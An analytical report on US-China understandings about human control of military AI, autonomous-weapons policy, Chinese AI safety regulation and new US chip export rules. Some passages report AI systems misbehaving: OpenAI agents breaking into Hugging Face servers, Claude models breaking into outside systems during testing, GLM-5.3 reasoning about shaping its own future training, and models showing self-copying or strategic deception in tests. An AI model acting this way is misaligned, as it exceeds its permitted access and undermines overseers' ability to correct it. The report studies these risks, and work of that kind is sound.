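The drone is harder to classify. An officer tells it to search a patch of sea for two hours and attack any enemy radar it finds. He chooses the area and the kind of target, but nobody chooses which ship it hits. Whether a human was involved depends on whether the relevant decision is the launch or the choice of ship. A government could also argue that one drone is not a "major" action, and then make the same argument about each drone in a swarm of 500.

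### Whether Beijing has confirmed the account

By early December, China did not appear to have confirmed or denied what Bessent said. Its 19 November readout contains no military agreement, and Xi's sentence in it on human control is about AI in general.

Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, took questions about Shenzhen on 20 November, but none concerned military AI (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2026*, 2026). The ministry posted the transcript at 6:43 p.m. in Beijing, early morning in New York, so Guo had probably not heard of the interview. At his next briefing, on 23 November, reporters pressed him about the meeting with Putin and about the International Criminal Court.

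The defence ministry had a better opening on 26 November, when a reporter mentioned the Shenzhen meeting and asked whether China would welcome a visit by the American defence secretary. According to the ministry's transcript, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), the spokesman, Chen Xi, replied that China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the two presidents' "important common understandings" (重要共识). Those could include an understanding on military AI, but Chinese officials use the phrase for almost anything the leaders have agreed, and Chen did not mention AI in his answer.

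In May, four days after Trump's visit ended, Guo publicly confirmed on Beijing's behalf what Bessent had said about the AI dialogue, as The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* noted. Two weeks after the Shenzhen interview, Guo had said nothing comparable about weapons.

Chinese officials have avoided a direct answer on this subject before. In November 2023 a reporter asked the defence ministry about press reports that China and the United States might agree to limit unsupervised military AI. The spokesman, Wu Qian, neither confirmed nor denied them, according to the ministry's record of the briefing. He cited China's papers to the UN and said that countries should ensure weapons stay "forever under human control" (永远处于人类控制之下).

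Bessent's account may be accurate. What he described is close to China's public position, so Xi would have had little reason to object if Trump raised it. But Xi could have agreed with the principle in conversation without accepting a new commitment, and China's silence doesn't show whether he accepted one.

### China's position on autonomous weapons

In December 2021, China set out its general policy on military AI in a position paper submitted to UN arms control talks in Geneva. China asked governments to keep weapons that use AI under human control and make sure people can stop them at any time. It also called for humans to be responsible for the results and sufficiently involved throughout a weapon's life, from design to use. It urged major powers in particular not to seek absolute military advantage. The paper included no means of checking whether China or anyone else followed the policy.

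The defence ministry has since used the same principles to criticise the United States. In March 2026 a reporter asked about American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, and about reports that the Pentagon wanted companies to allow unrestricted military use of their models. The spokesman, Jiang Bin, replied that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He objected to "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and to letting AI "excessively affect war decisions". The second objection could apply to the officer with ten seconds for each building, so Jiang asked for more than the presidents agreed to, by Bessent's account.

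In negotiations over a possible ban, however, China has defined the weapons it would prohibit very narrowly. It listed five characteristics in a 2018 paper to the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, and used them again in 2022 to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough force to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
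- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and injures regardless of the conditions, the setting or the target.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

Analysts generally read the list as prohibiting only weapons with all five traits, which would cover almost nothing. The drone in the example kills without anyone choosing its target, but it attacks only radar and does not teach itself new abilities. A recall button would be enough to exempt it. Armies also have little use for a weapon they cannot stop, and international law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China could support a treaty on these terms and give up hardly any weapon it might want to build.

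China calls other autonomous weapons "acceptable" if they remain under human control, which in the 2022 paper includes the ability to suspend them at any time. This condition is hard to meet in a war, because an enemy that jams a drone's radio link also prevents its operator from suspending it. The drone must then either turn back by itself or continue without human control, and China's criteria do not settle which it should do.

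### The American directive on autonomous weapons

American policy also permits weapons that choose their own targets. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

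The Pentagon left "appropriate" undefined so that the amount of human judgment required could vary with the weapon and the setting. A commander who decides where and when to release a drone may be exercising enough judgment, even if nobody approves the final attack.

The directive controls such weapons mainly through procedure. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces receive them. The Pentagon also requires realistic testing and a legal review. Some operator-supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks do not need the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when there is an urgent military need.

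The 2023 version of the directive was still in use in February 2026, when OpenAI published terms of its Pentagon agreement that cited it by date. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has revised the directive since Trump's June memorandum. Hegseth could change or withdraw it without asking Congress.

The directive matters more now that AI companies supply the armed forces with their most capable models. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" of their models on classified networks, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). One purpose was to "augment warfighter decision-making", which could include drawing up target lists. Under a standard of lawful use, the limits come mostly from the government's own laws and policies, so if the Pentagon relaxed a rule for itself, it would also relax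 the limit for its suppliers.

Neither country's policy therefore requires a human to choose every target. The Pentagon emphasises reviewing weapons before they are fielded, while Chinese diplomats emphasise being able to stop them afterwards. Bessent's rule against autonomy in "major military actions" would add to both policies if the governments defined "major". Without a definition, each government could say its existing policy already complied.

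### Three summits on military AI

Countries have tried to draw up broader principles at a series of international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China and the United States endorsed the general call to action from the February 2023 summit in The Hague.

They disagreed at the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024. Nearly 100 countries took part, and the summit's blueprint said that humans should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that the United States supported the blueprint but China did not, although it was not binding. Two months later, Xi accepted the same principle in Lima.

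China may have been more willing to make the commitment to Washington alone because it prefers the UN for multilateral agreements and had not led the Seoul process. Beijing could also have disliked any of the blueprint's many other provisions. Its refusal is therefore poor evidence that China wanted to let AI launch nuclear weapons.

Neither the United States nor China joined the declaration at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only about 35 of the 85 countries present signed it. The two largest military AI powers had both endorsed a vaguer, less detailed text three years earlier. The head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, still spoke at A Coruña in favour of "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The two countries were left with the Lima sentence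 and, from November, Bessent's account.

### Whether a promise nobody can check is worth having

Supporters of such statements can point out that a promise needs less verification when keeping it suits both sides, and no president wants a computer to start a nuclear war without his approval. The Lima statement lets each government tell the other that it has ruled this out, and officials can cite it if a contractor or general proposes automating a launch. It also gives an officer in Beijing who receives a strange signal from American nuclear forces slightly more reason to suspect a malfunction or human error before assuming that a machine has authority to fire.

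Since 2014 the two countries have had non-binding rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. According to the defence ministry, officers met in Shanghai on 18–20 November, at the same time as the APEC summit, to review how the rules had worked over a year. Neither side can force the other to follow them, but each can compare them with what a ship or pilot did. The two militaries could approach human control of weapons in the same way if they agreed on procedures specific enough to discuss.

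The case against is that autonomy leaves much less evidence than a dangerous manoeuvre at sea. The same drone might need an officer's approval to attack in one software mode and attack by itself in another, and someone watching the explosion could not tell which mode it was in. The pressure to switch to the autonomous mode would be greatest during a war, when jamming cuts off operators and waiting for approval gives the enemy time to fire first. Even an inspector who examined the drone the day before a battle would learn little about how its owner used it in the fighting.

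Vague wording makes this worse, because a government cannot break a rule that requires only that a human be "involved". The government may even find such a rule useful, because it can claim human control when an officer approves 300 targets in 50 minutes, even though the software makes nearly all the decisions. People outside the armed forces might then worry less about military AI than they should.

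The history of the sentence about nuclear war supports both sides. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on it in Geneva in 1985, two years before they signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and let inspectors verify this. In January 2022 Russia repeated the sentence with the other four powers, then invaded Ukraine the next month and made nuclear threats. The sentence was useful in the 1980s because both leaders wanted to go further, but it did not restrain Vladimir Putin when he saw an advantage in making threats.

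On this evidence, the Lima statement is more useful than the understanding Bessent described, although it covers far less. It concerns only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which both leaders want to keep for themselves, and few people could sincerely disagree about whether a human made that decision. For target lists and drones, the two armed forces would first have to decide what an officer must know and be able to do before an attack. They already have a group that could start this work. Its officers met in Washington on 2–3 November to discuss crisis communication and how to avoid misjudgment, according to *2026年11月中旬国防部例行新闻发布* (2026) from China's Ministry of National Defense, but the ministry's summary of the meeting does not mention AI.

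## What human control means in China's own rules

On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen talks, Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" on AI, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs. In China, such guardrails would have to reach developers through domestic rules. Chinese officials already have a good deal of power over AI companies, including a say in which chatbots may launch, but they use it mainly to control what AI systems write and show. They address the risk of AI systems escaping their operators' control mostly in guidance, which companies can legally ignore.

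### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The fullest official Chinese text on loss of control is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued on 15 September 2025 by the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body. It is therefore the closest thing to an official explanation of what "under human control" requires of a developer. The government drafted it with research organisations and leading companies, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025). TC260 introduced the first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), to carry out China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

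Both versions describe a danger that Western AI safety researchers would recognise, in which a future system acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for power. Version 2.0 also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called this a "major leap", according to China Daily (2025), because the aim had grown from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. In a commentary on the internet regulator's website, Wang wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

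The drafters also use 失控, the Chinese term for loss of control, in another sense, to describe how knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons could spread if AI models taught it to the wrong people. In that case the model is still doing what its user asked.

Version 2.0 sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from how people use it, and secondary effects on society such as lost jobs. Xi used the words for "inherent" (内生) and "secondary" (衍生) in Shanghai in July 2026, so his speechwriters probably drew on the framework. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, noted in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the committee also added principles for grading risks and more measures for each stage of a system's life. The grade depends on where people use the system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread.

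The drafters want people to make the final decision at key points in a system's operation and to be able to cut it off in an emergency. If an AI agent managed a city's power grid, for example, an engineer would have to approve any decision to black out a district, and a switch would return the grid to manual operation. The drafters set no standard for how quickly such a switch must work or how to check that the agent could not learn to avoid it.

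The framework is not binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described it as soft influence from a regulator that had not rushed into new binding law and preferred to update its guidance every year. No version 3.0 seems to have come out in September 2026. In May 2026 the committee issued ethics guidelines that call for human leadership over AI systems, but these are only a "principle-based and reference technical document", according to the World Internet Conference (2026).

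This committee's guidance still carries weight. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260 the country's most influential AI standards body and reports growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Companies that ignore the committee's advice may find that a later rule requires them to follow it.

### What the binding rules target

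China made its binding rules one product at a time. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) that the country had begun with small, quick rules for specific problems, and that a general law would follow once officials had more experience.

| Rule | In force since | Main duty | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register algorithms that can sway public opinion | Political content, addiction, unfair pricing, harm to minors |
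| Provisions on "deep synthesis" | January 2023 | Verify users and label realistic fakes | Fraud, false news |
| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Assess and register public services | Political content, discrimination, misuse of personal data |
| Measures on labelling AI content | September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden marks | Fraud, false news |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Mostly duties for the state | AI risks in general |

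Under the 2023 measures, a company must assess and register any public AI service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most general-purpose chatbots. TC260's requirements for the assessment, issued in February 2024, list 31 risks. Eight of them concern violations of "core socialist values", such as content that undermines state power or national unity. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, harm to people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

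A company tests its chatbot by drawing at least 1,000 questions at random from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. In the same document, the committee advises companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it attaches no test questions or pass mark to that advice.

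The labelling rules help a viewer recognise a fake video of a politician, but they do not affect what an AI agent does inside a computer network. Draft rules on companion chatbots, which the internet regulator published in December 2025, come closer to literal human control because they would require a person to take over a conversation when a user speaks of suicide. But they are meant to protect vulnerable users, including minors, from a product that is working as designed.

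The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law is broader. Zhi described it as a legal basis for trustworthy, reliable and controllable AI, according to Legal Daily. The clause mostly commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical rules and monitoring risks, and does not specify how a company should keep a model under control.

These rules also apply too late to cover some of the accidents that have caused alarm. The 2023 measures exempt systems not offered to the public, and several of the best-known incidents of 2026 happened during testing. iFeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) recounted how OpenAI models broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluations and found three cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. A similar accident at a Chinese laboratory would fall under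 ordinary cybersecurity law but not the rules on registering AI services.

Liability rules may give AI companies some reason to keep their agents under control. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) summarises a Supreme People's Court opinion that makes providers of AI software liable only if they are at fault. Under the official commentary, developers and providers owe a higher duty of care for more autonomous systems, and the standard is stricter for robots. A company whose agent deleted a customer's records might therefore find it harder to defend itself than one whose chatbot gave a wrong answer. However, a court can act only after the damage is done, and only if someone sues.

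### The 3 November announcement

China still has no national law devoted to AI. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang said the government would also speed up rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

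The life-cycle standards could matter more than the law's title. If they covered development and testing, officials could apply the AI rules before a public launch, which they cannot do now. iFeng reported that Wang also said developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. A legal duty to disclose them would make the planned incident channel with Washington more useful.

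In return, Wang offered companies transition periods, guidance to reduce the cost of compliance, and "sandboxes" in which particular industries could test products under supervision and looser rules.

Wang told reporters that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world that year, and that no company, industry or country could solve the problem alone. Wang also said a Chinese model had helped respond to an international emergency, but did not name the emergency (Sina Finance, *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对*, 2026).

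Chinese officials had promised faster legislation before. The justice minister made a similar promise in March, and in May the cabinet and the legislature both put AI in their annual plans. The legislature told officials to research and draft a bill but set no date for reviewing it, saying only that it would do so "as circumstances allow". On 31 July the planning agency's own spokesman, Jiang Yi, said it would speed up work on an AI law, as *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported. Wang did not announce a published draft in November.

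Local governments are trying out rules in the meantime. Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) presented local AI laws as a way to explore options for national safety regulation. Zhi's list of priorities for the next three to five years included access to training data, stronger registration rules and clearer liability, but not preventing loss of control.

### The Qiushi essay

Two days before the leaders' meeting opened in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), published a much starker warning. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival.

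In English, "intelligence explosion" usually means AI systems designing better AI systems, which design better ones still, faster than people can follow. The Chinese term, 智能爆发, may be less precise. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers understand it more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

The warning is one sentence in a long paragraph that first mentions deepfakes, criminal attacks on water and electricity systems, and military algorithms that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing Yuan does not name a model that has escaped its constraints or explain how an intelligence explosion would start.

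Qing Yuan's remedies are mild for a threat to human survival. The essay calls for "red lines" for safety but does not specify any, and repeats Xi's July formula for keeping AI under human control. Qing Yuan wants industry to have room to experiment and does not ask developers to slow down. Governments, in Qing Yuan's view, should build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. They would then address the risk of losing control of AI late, even though it would be the most urgent problem if Qing Yuan is right about the models.

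The journal gave no affiliation for Qing Yuan, which may be a pen name. *Qiushi* belongs to the party's Central Committee, and officials read it to learn how the leadership wants them to think about a subject. Its editors are very unlikely to have printed a claim about human extinction that the leadership considered unacceptable. Eleven days later the journal's website republished the passage, which suggests that nobody senior had objected. But a signed essay has less authority than a speech by Xi or an editorial in the journal's own name, and it contains no orders to ministries.

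According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who co-wrote the 2025 study of the framework, called the essay's wording on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. His assessment is about how far Chinese official language has moved, so it could be right even if the essay expresses the journal's own view and no change of policy, a possibility jacquesthibs allowed.

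### What Chinese developers do

Some Chinese laboratories are working towards the kind of self-improvement that could lead to an intelligence explosion. jacquesthibs reported that Zhipu, a Beijing company, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

Few Chinese developers have published rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, provided the clearest example in July 2025, when it published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. None of the Chinese and foreign models they tested crossed a red line, but some reasoning models reached the yellow zone in tests of self-copying or strategic deception.

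The large commercial developers have mostly made promises. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but these did not oblige them to publish the point at which they would stop. A year later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded three Chinese developers: Zhipu (known internationally as Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. All three received grades in the D range, while the best American companies got only a C+.

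A 2026 test by Apollo Research, an outside safety laboratory, bears directly on human control. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without being prompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. China's registration tests would probably miss this because they check a chatbot's answers, not its behaviour in training.

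Moonshot, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 after taking the unusual precaution of removing material on cyberattacks from its training to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the remaining skill probably came from ordinary programming, since a model that can repair software can often work out how to break it.

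On 4 November Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone with powerful enough computers can now run a copy and train it further, perhaps on the material Moonshot left out. That takes more effort than persuading a model to answer a request it has refused, but an organised group of hackers could do it. Moonshot cannot monitor or recall the copies. By 3 December the model led all open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). It is therefore likely to attract many users.

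A copy of Kimi may still be under human control if its user can shut it down. But its developer, which the 2023 Initiative made responsible for control, no longer controls that copy, and neither does any Chinese official. The same applies to other leading Chinese models. In *从技术变革到全球治理*, Zhou Li (2026) listed Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 as open-weight releases and praised them as a challenge to closed American models.

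Zhou also celebrated GLM-5.3's score of 84.5 on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, which put it ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. A month later, Moonshot advertised a lower hacking score as a safety measure. No published Chinese rule appears to limit hacking ability, so each company can decide whether to treat a high score as an achievement or a danger.

### Control of information or control of machines

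One reading is that "control" mainly means the state's control of information. The binding rules support this reading because they include detailed tests for political content but none for whether a model resists being shut down. Sheehan and Singer found the party's focus on "information content" as firm as ever in the 2025 framework, alongside the newer concerns. One of the texts Cowhig (2026) gathered in *Preventing AI Doomsday* is about keeping training data ideologically pure.

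China's work on technical standards has a similar focus. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), published five days after Xi's talks with Trump, named deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models (corrupting the data they learn from) as the risks to address, but did not mention loss of control.

But censorship alone does not explain why TC260's experts wrote about machines that copy themselves and seek power, or why the party journal *Qiushi* told Chinese officials that AI might threaten human survival. *Qiushi* is mainly for readers inside the party, so these texts were not only for show abroad.

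The evidence suggests that concern about losing control of AI has reached policy but not yet the rules that can stop a product. Officials discuss the risk and experts have written guidance on it, but the legal duties still reflect older worries. Timing may be part of the reason, since the main rules on generative AI date from 2023, when Chinese models were weaker and few officials would have expected one to escape. That explanation is getting weaker, because the committee that wrote the 31-risk test could have added questions about shutdown and self-copying at any time since.

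Chinese regulators could also act more easily than most. They already require companies to test and register chatbots before launch, so they could add a test for dangerous behaviour without building a new system. They would have to extend that test to models still in the laboratory and to the release of weights, where a mistake is hardest to reverse. Limits on open weights would hurt Chinese companies, which rely on free models to win users abroad.

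The draft national law should show how much weight officials give the concern against these costs. If they mainly turn the existing registration rules into a statute, as Zhi recommended, Chinese AI law will remain centred on political content. A duty to test models for loss of control before release would give Xi's phrase a legal meaning it now lacks.

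## The new chip restrictions and the dispute over China's motives

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi asked Trump for closer coordination on AI, the US Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to use American AI chips, including chips they rent abroad. Chinese officials called the new rule coercion. The dispute affects how people interpret Xi's appeal, because a government that wants American technology has a reason to ask for cooperation on AI whether or not it fears accidents.

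### How the chip rule works

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, concluded in 2009 that they did not cover selling computing power over a network. It repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May 2026 the bureau made clear that Chinese-owned companies outside China also needed a licence to receive advanced chips (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). But a Malaysian company could still buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese one.

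The November rule narrows this gap with two licence requirements. The first requires a supplier to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The second applies to advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

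The limit on rented computing power is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200, the best chip China may buy, rates about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. Developers train the most advanced models on tens of thousands of chips. A Chinese company could still rent enough computing power for small projects, but not enough to train a leading model.

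Suppose a Malaysian company wants to buy 5,000 H200s and rent 1,000 of them to developers in Beijing. Its supplier would need a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia. The supplier would also need one if the data centre were in Norway, because renting 1,000 chips to Chinese customers exceeds the limit. The rule counts linked data centres together, so splitting the chips between two linked sites would not avoid the limit, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already served Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Online shops and social media companies may keep using rented chips for their recommendation systems.

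The rule's stated purpose is to hinder companies from "countries of concern" that use American chips to train advanced models (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). News reports first said it took effect immediately, but Morrison Foerster says it took effect when it was officially published on 19 November, the day of the Xi–Trump talks.

The Nvidia scandal probably affected the timing of the rule more than its content. Alice Huang, the woman at the centre of the scandal, used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the affair. But the rule runs to 132 pages and came only four days after Nvidia's chief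 executive resigned, so officials must have started work on it earlier. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill to restrict remote access by then.

The affair made further delay harder to defend. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The Commerce Department then said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule.

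On 17 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the rule ran counter to what the two sides had agreed and accused Washington of overstretching national security, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Xi had made the same complaint in Shanghai in July, directly after appealing for human control of AI. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Four of the five countries that now need licences belong to APEC, so the rule also affected some of Xi's guests in Shenzhen.

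### The H200 and Bessent's claim about orders

Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chip, but the company's more advanced Blackwell chips remained banned from direct export to China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). A January 2026 rule set conditions for the sales (Federal Register, 2026). A supplier may ship no more than half as many chips of a given type to China and Macau as it ships to American customers. The buyer must screen out unauthorised users, and an independent laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves the United States.

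Chinese demand for the chip is difficult to measure because the published figures count different things.

| What the figure counts | H200s and comparable chips |
|---|---|
| Chips that Nvidia and its rival AMD applied to sell | More than 3.4 million |
| Chips that the US government had approved by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 |
| H200s in storage in Hong Kong, reported in November | About 600,000 |
| H200s that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained | About 10,000 |

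The first two figures come from licence records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Mast, a Republican, published them on the day of the Shenzhen talks. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported that the approved buyers included Tencent (150,000 chips) and Alibaba (75,000), which the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) pointed out that the records are marked "Approved, not shipped".

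Bessent said on 20 November that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chips. He was right that few had reached Chinese companies. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, called the shipments "trivial" in July. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, but has since stopped shipping them. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

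"Orders" is misleading, though, because it suggests that Chinese companies did not want the chips. Nvidia and AMD probably would not have applied to sell 3.4 million without interested customers. The chips were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, so Nvidia had probably not yet counted most of the 600,000 as sales. The Chinese government was therefore holding back American chips that Washington was willing to let companies sell, while protesting against limits on other chips.

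Bessent also said no further restrictions were needed, but many in Congress disagree. Senators have proposed letting Congress review chip licences, tracking chips after export, and making allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

### Accusations of copying and Bessent's case for a lead

On 8 September US law enforcement agencies also accused Chinese developers of taking AI technology from American models through "distillation" on an industrial scale. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. The developer never sees the strong model's weights, but can still benefit partly from the computing power that went into it.

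The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation the next day. Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, reported in *China Rejects US Accusations Regarding AI, Calls It Deliberate Attack* (2026) that embassy spokesperson Liu Chang called the American claims a "deliberate attack" on China's progress in AI and said the industry had grown through self-reliance. Sputnik added that distillation is widely used and legal. A company that does it may still break the terms it accepted to use the model. Liu's reply did not address whether Chinese companies had done so.

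Chip controls cannot stop distillation, because a developer can send its questions from an ordinary computer. The controls can make the answers less useful, since the developer needs chips to train its own model on them. American laboratories have more direct defences, such as blocking accounts that send a suspicious number of questions.

According to AsiaOne, Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. A lead could help if American companies used their stronger models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers found them. But an attacker needs only one unrepaired weakness, so a hospital running old software is vulnerable to an attacker using a mediocre Chinese model even if a much better American one exists.

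A lead also does not protect Americans from American models. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to ChinaTechNews, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, told *Newsweek* that an open-weight model from a Chinese company "came to the rescue". The break-in is probably the unnamed emergency that a Chinese planning official mentioned in November. Xie used the case to argue for open models, but one incident cannot show whether publishing weights helps defenders more than attackers overall.

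### Four explanations for Beijing's offer

One explanation is that Chinese leaders have become more worried about accidents and misuse. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group both saw the subject gain importance in official statements. The best evidence is that the party warned its own officials in *Qiushi*, where it had little need to impress foreigners. The main objection is that China's binding rules still do not require developers to test for loss of control. Xie's claim in *Newsweek* that "open source and openness do not create insecurity" is also hard to reconcile with this worry, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

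Others suspect that Beijing wants American technology or a slower American industry. ChinaTechNews reports that the Texas senator Ted Cruz has raised concerns that China is running an undercover campaign to turn Americans against AI so that it can win the race. Chinese officials provide the best evidence that access to technology is part of the offer. Xie told *Newsweek* that "technological decoupling, enclosure, and self-isolation are the real recipe for risk", implying that lifting American restrictions would make AI safer.

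China could still want the best chips, the machines that make them and rented computing power abroad, even though Beijing has been holding back the H200. It could be doing so to protect its chipmakers from a second-tier American product. The claim that Xi wants to slow American AI development has less support. He has not asked American companies to pause, and an undefined promise of human control would not delay any models. If the distillation accusations are true, Chinese developers also learn from American progress and would lose something if it stopped.

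Beijing may care more about its standing with other countries. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China and Johanna Costigan of DigiChina both saw China's proposals as a way to win over developing countries, and the World AI Cooperation Organization is the best evidence for this. Ng added that the Shenzhen summit gave Xi a chance to show he could maintain good relations with Washington while hosting a major regional meeting. But Xi raised human control privately with Trump and left it out of the AI passages of both his APEC speeches to other leaders and executives. The published readout reached a wider audience, but a government seeking approval abroad would probably have put the phrase in the speeches too.

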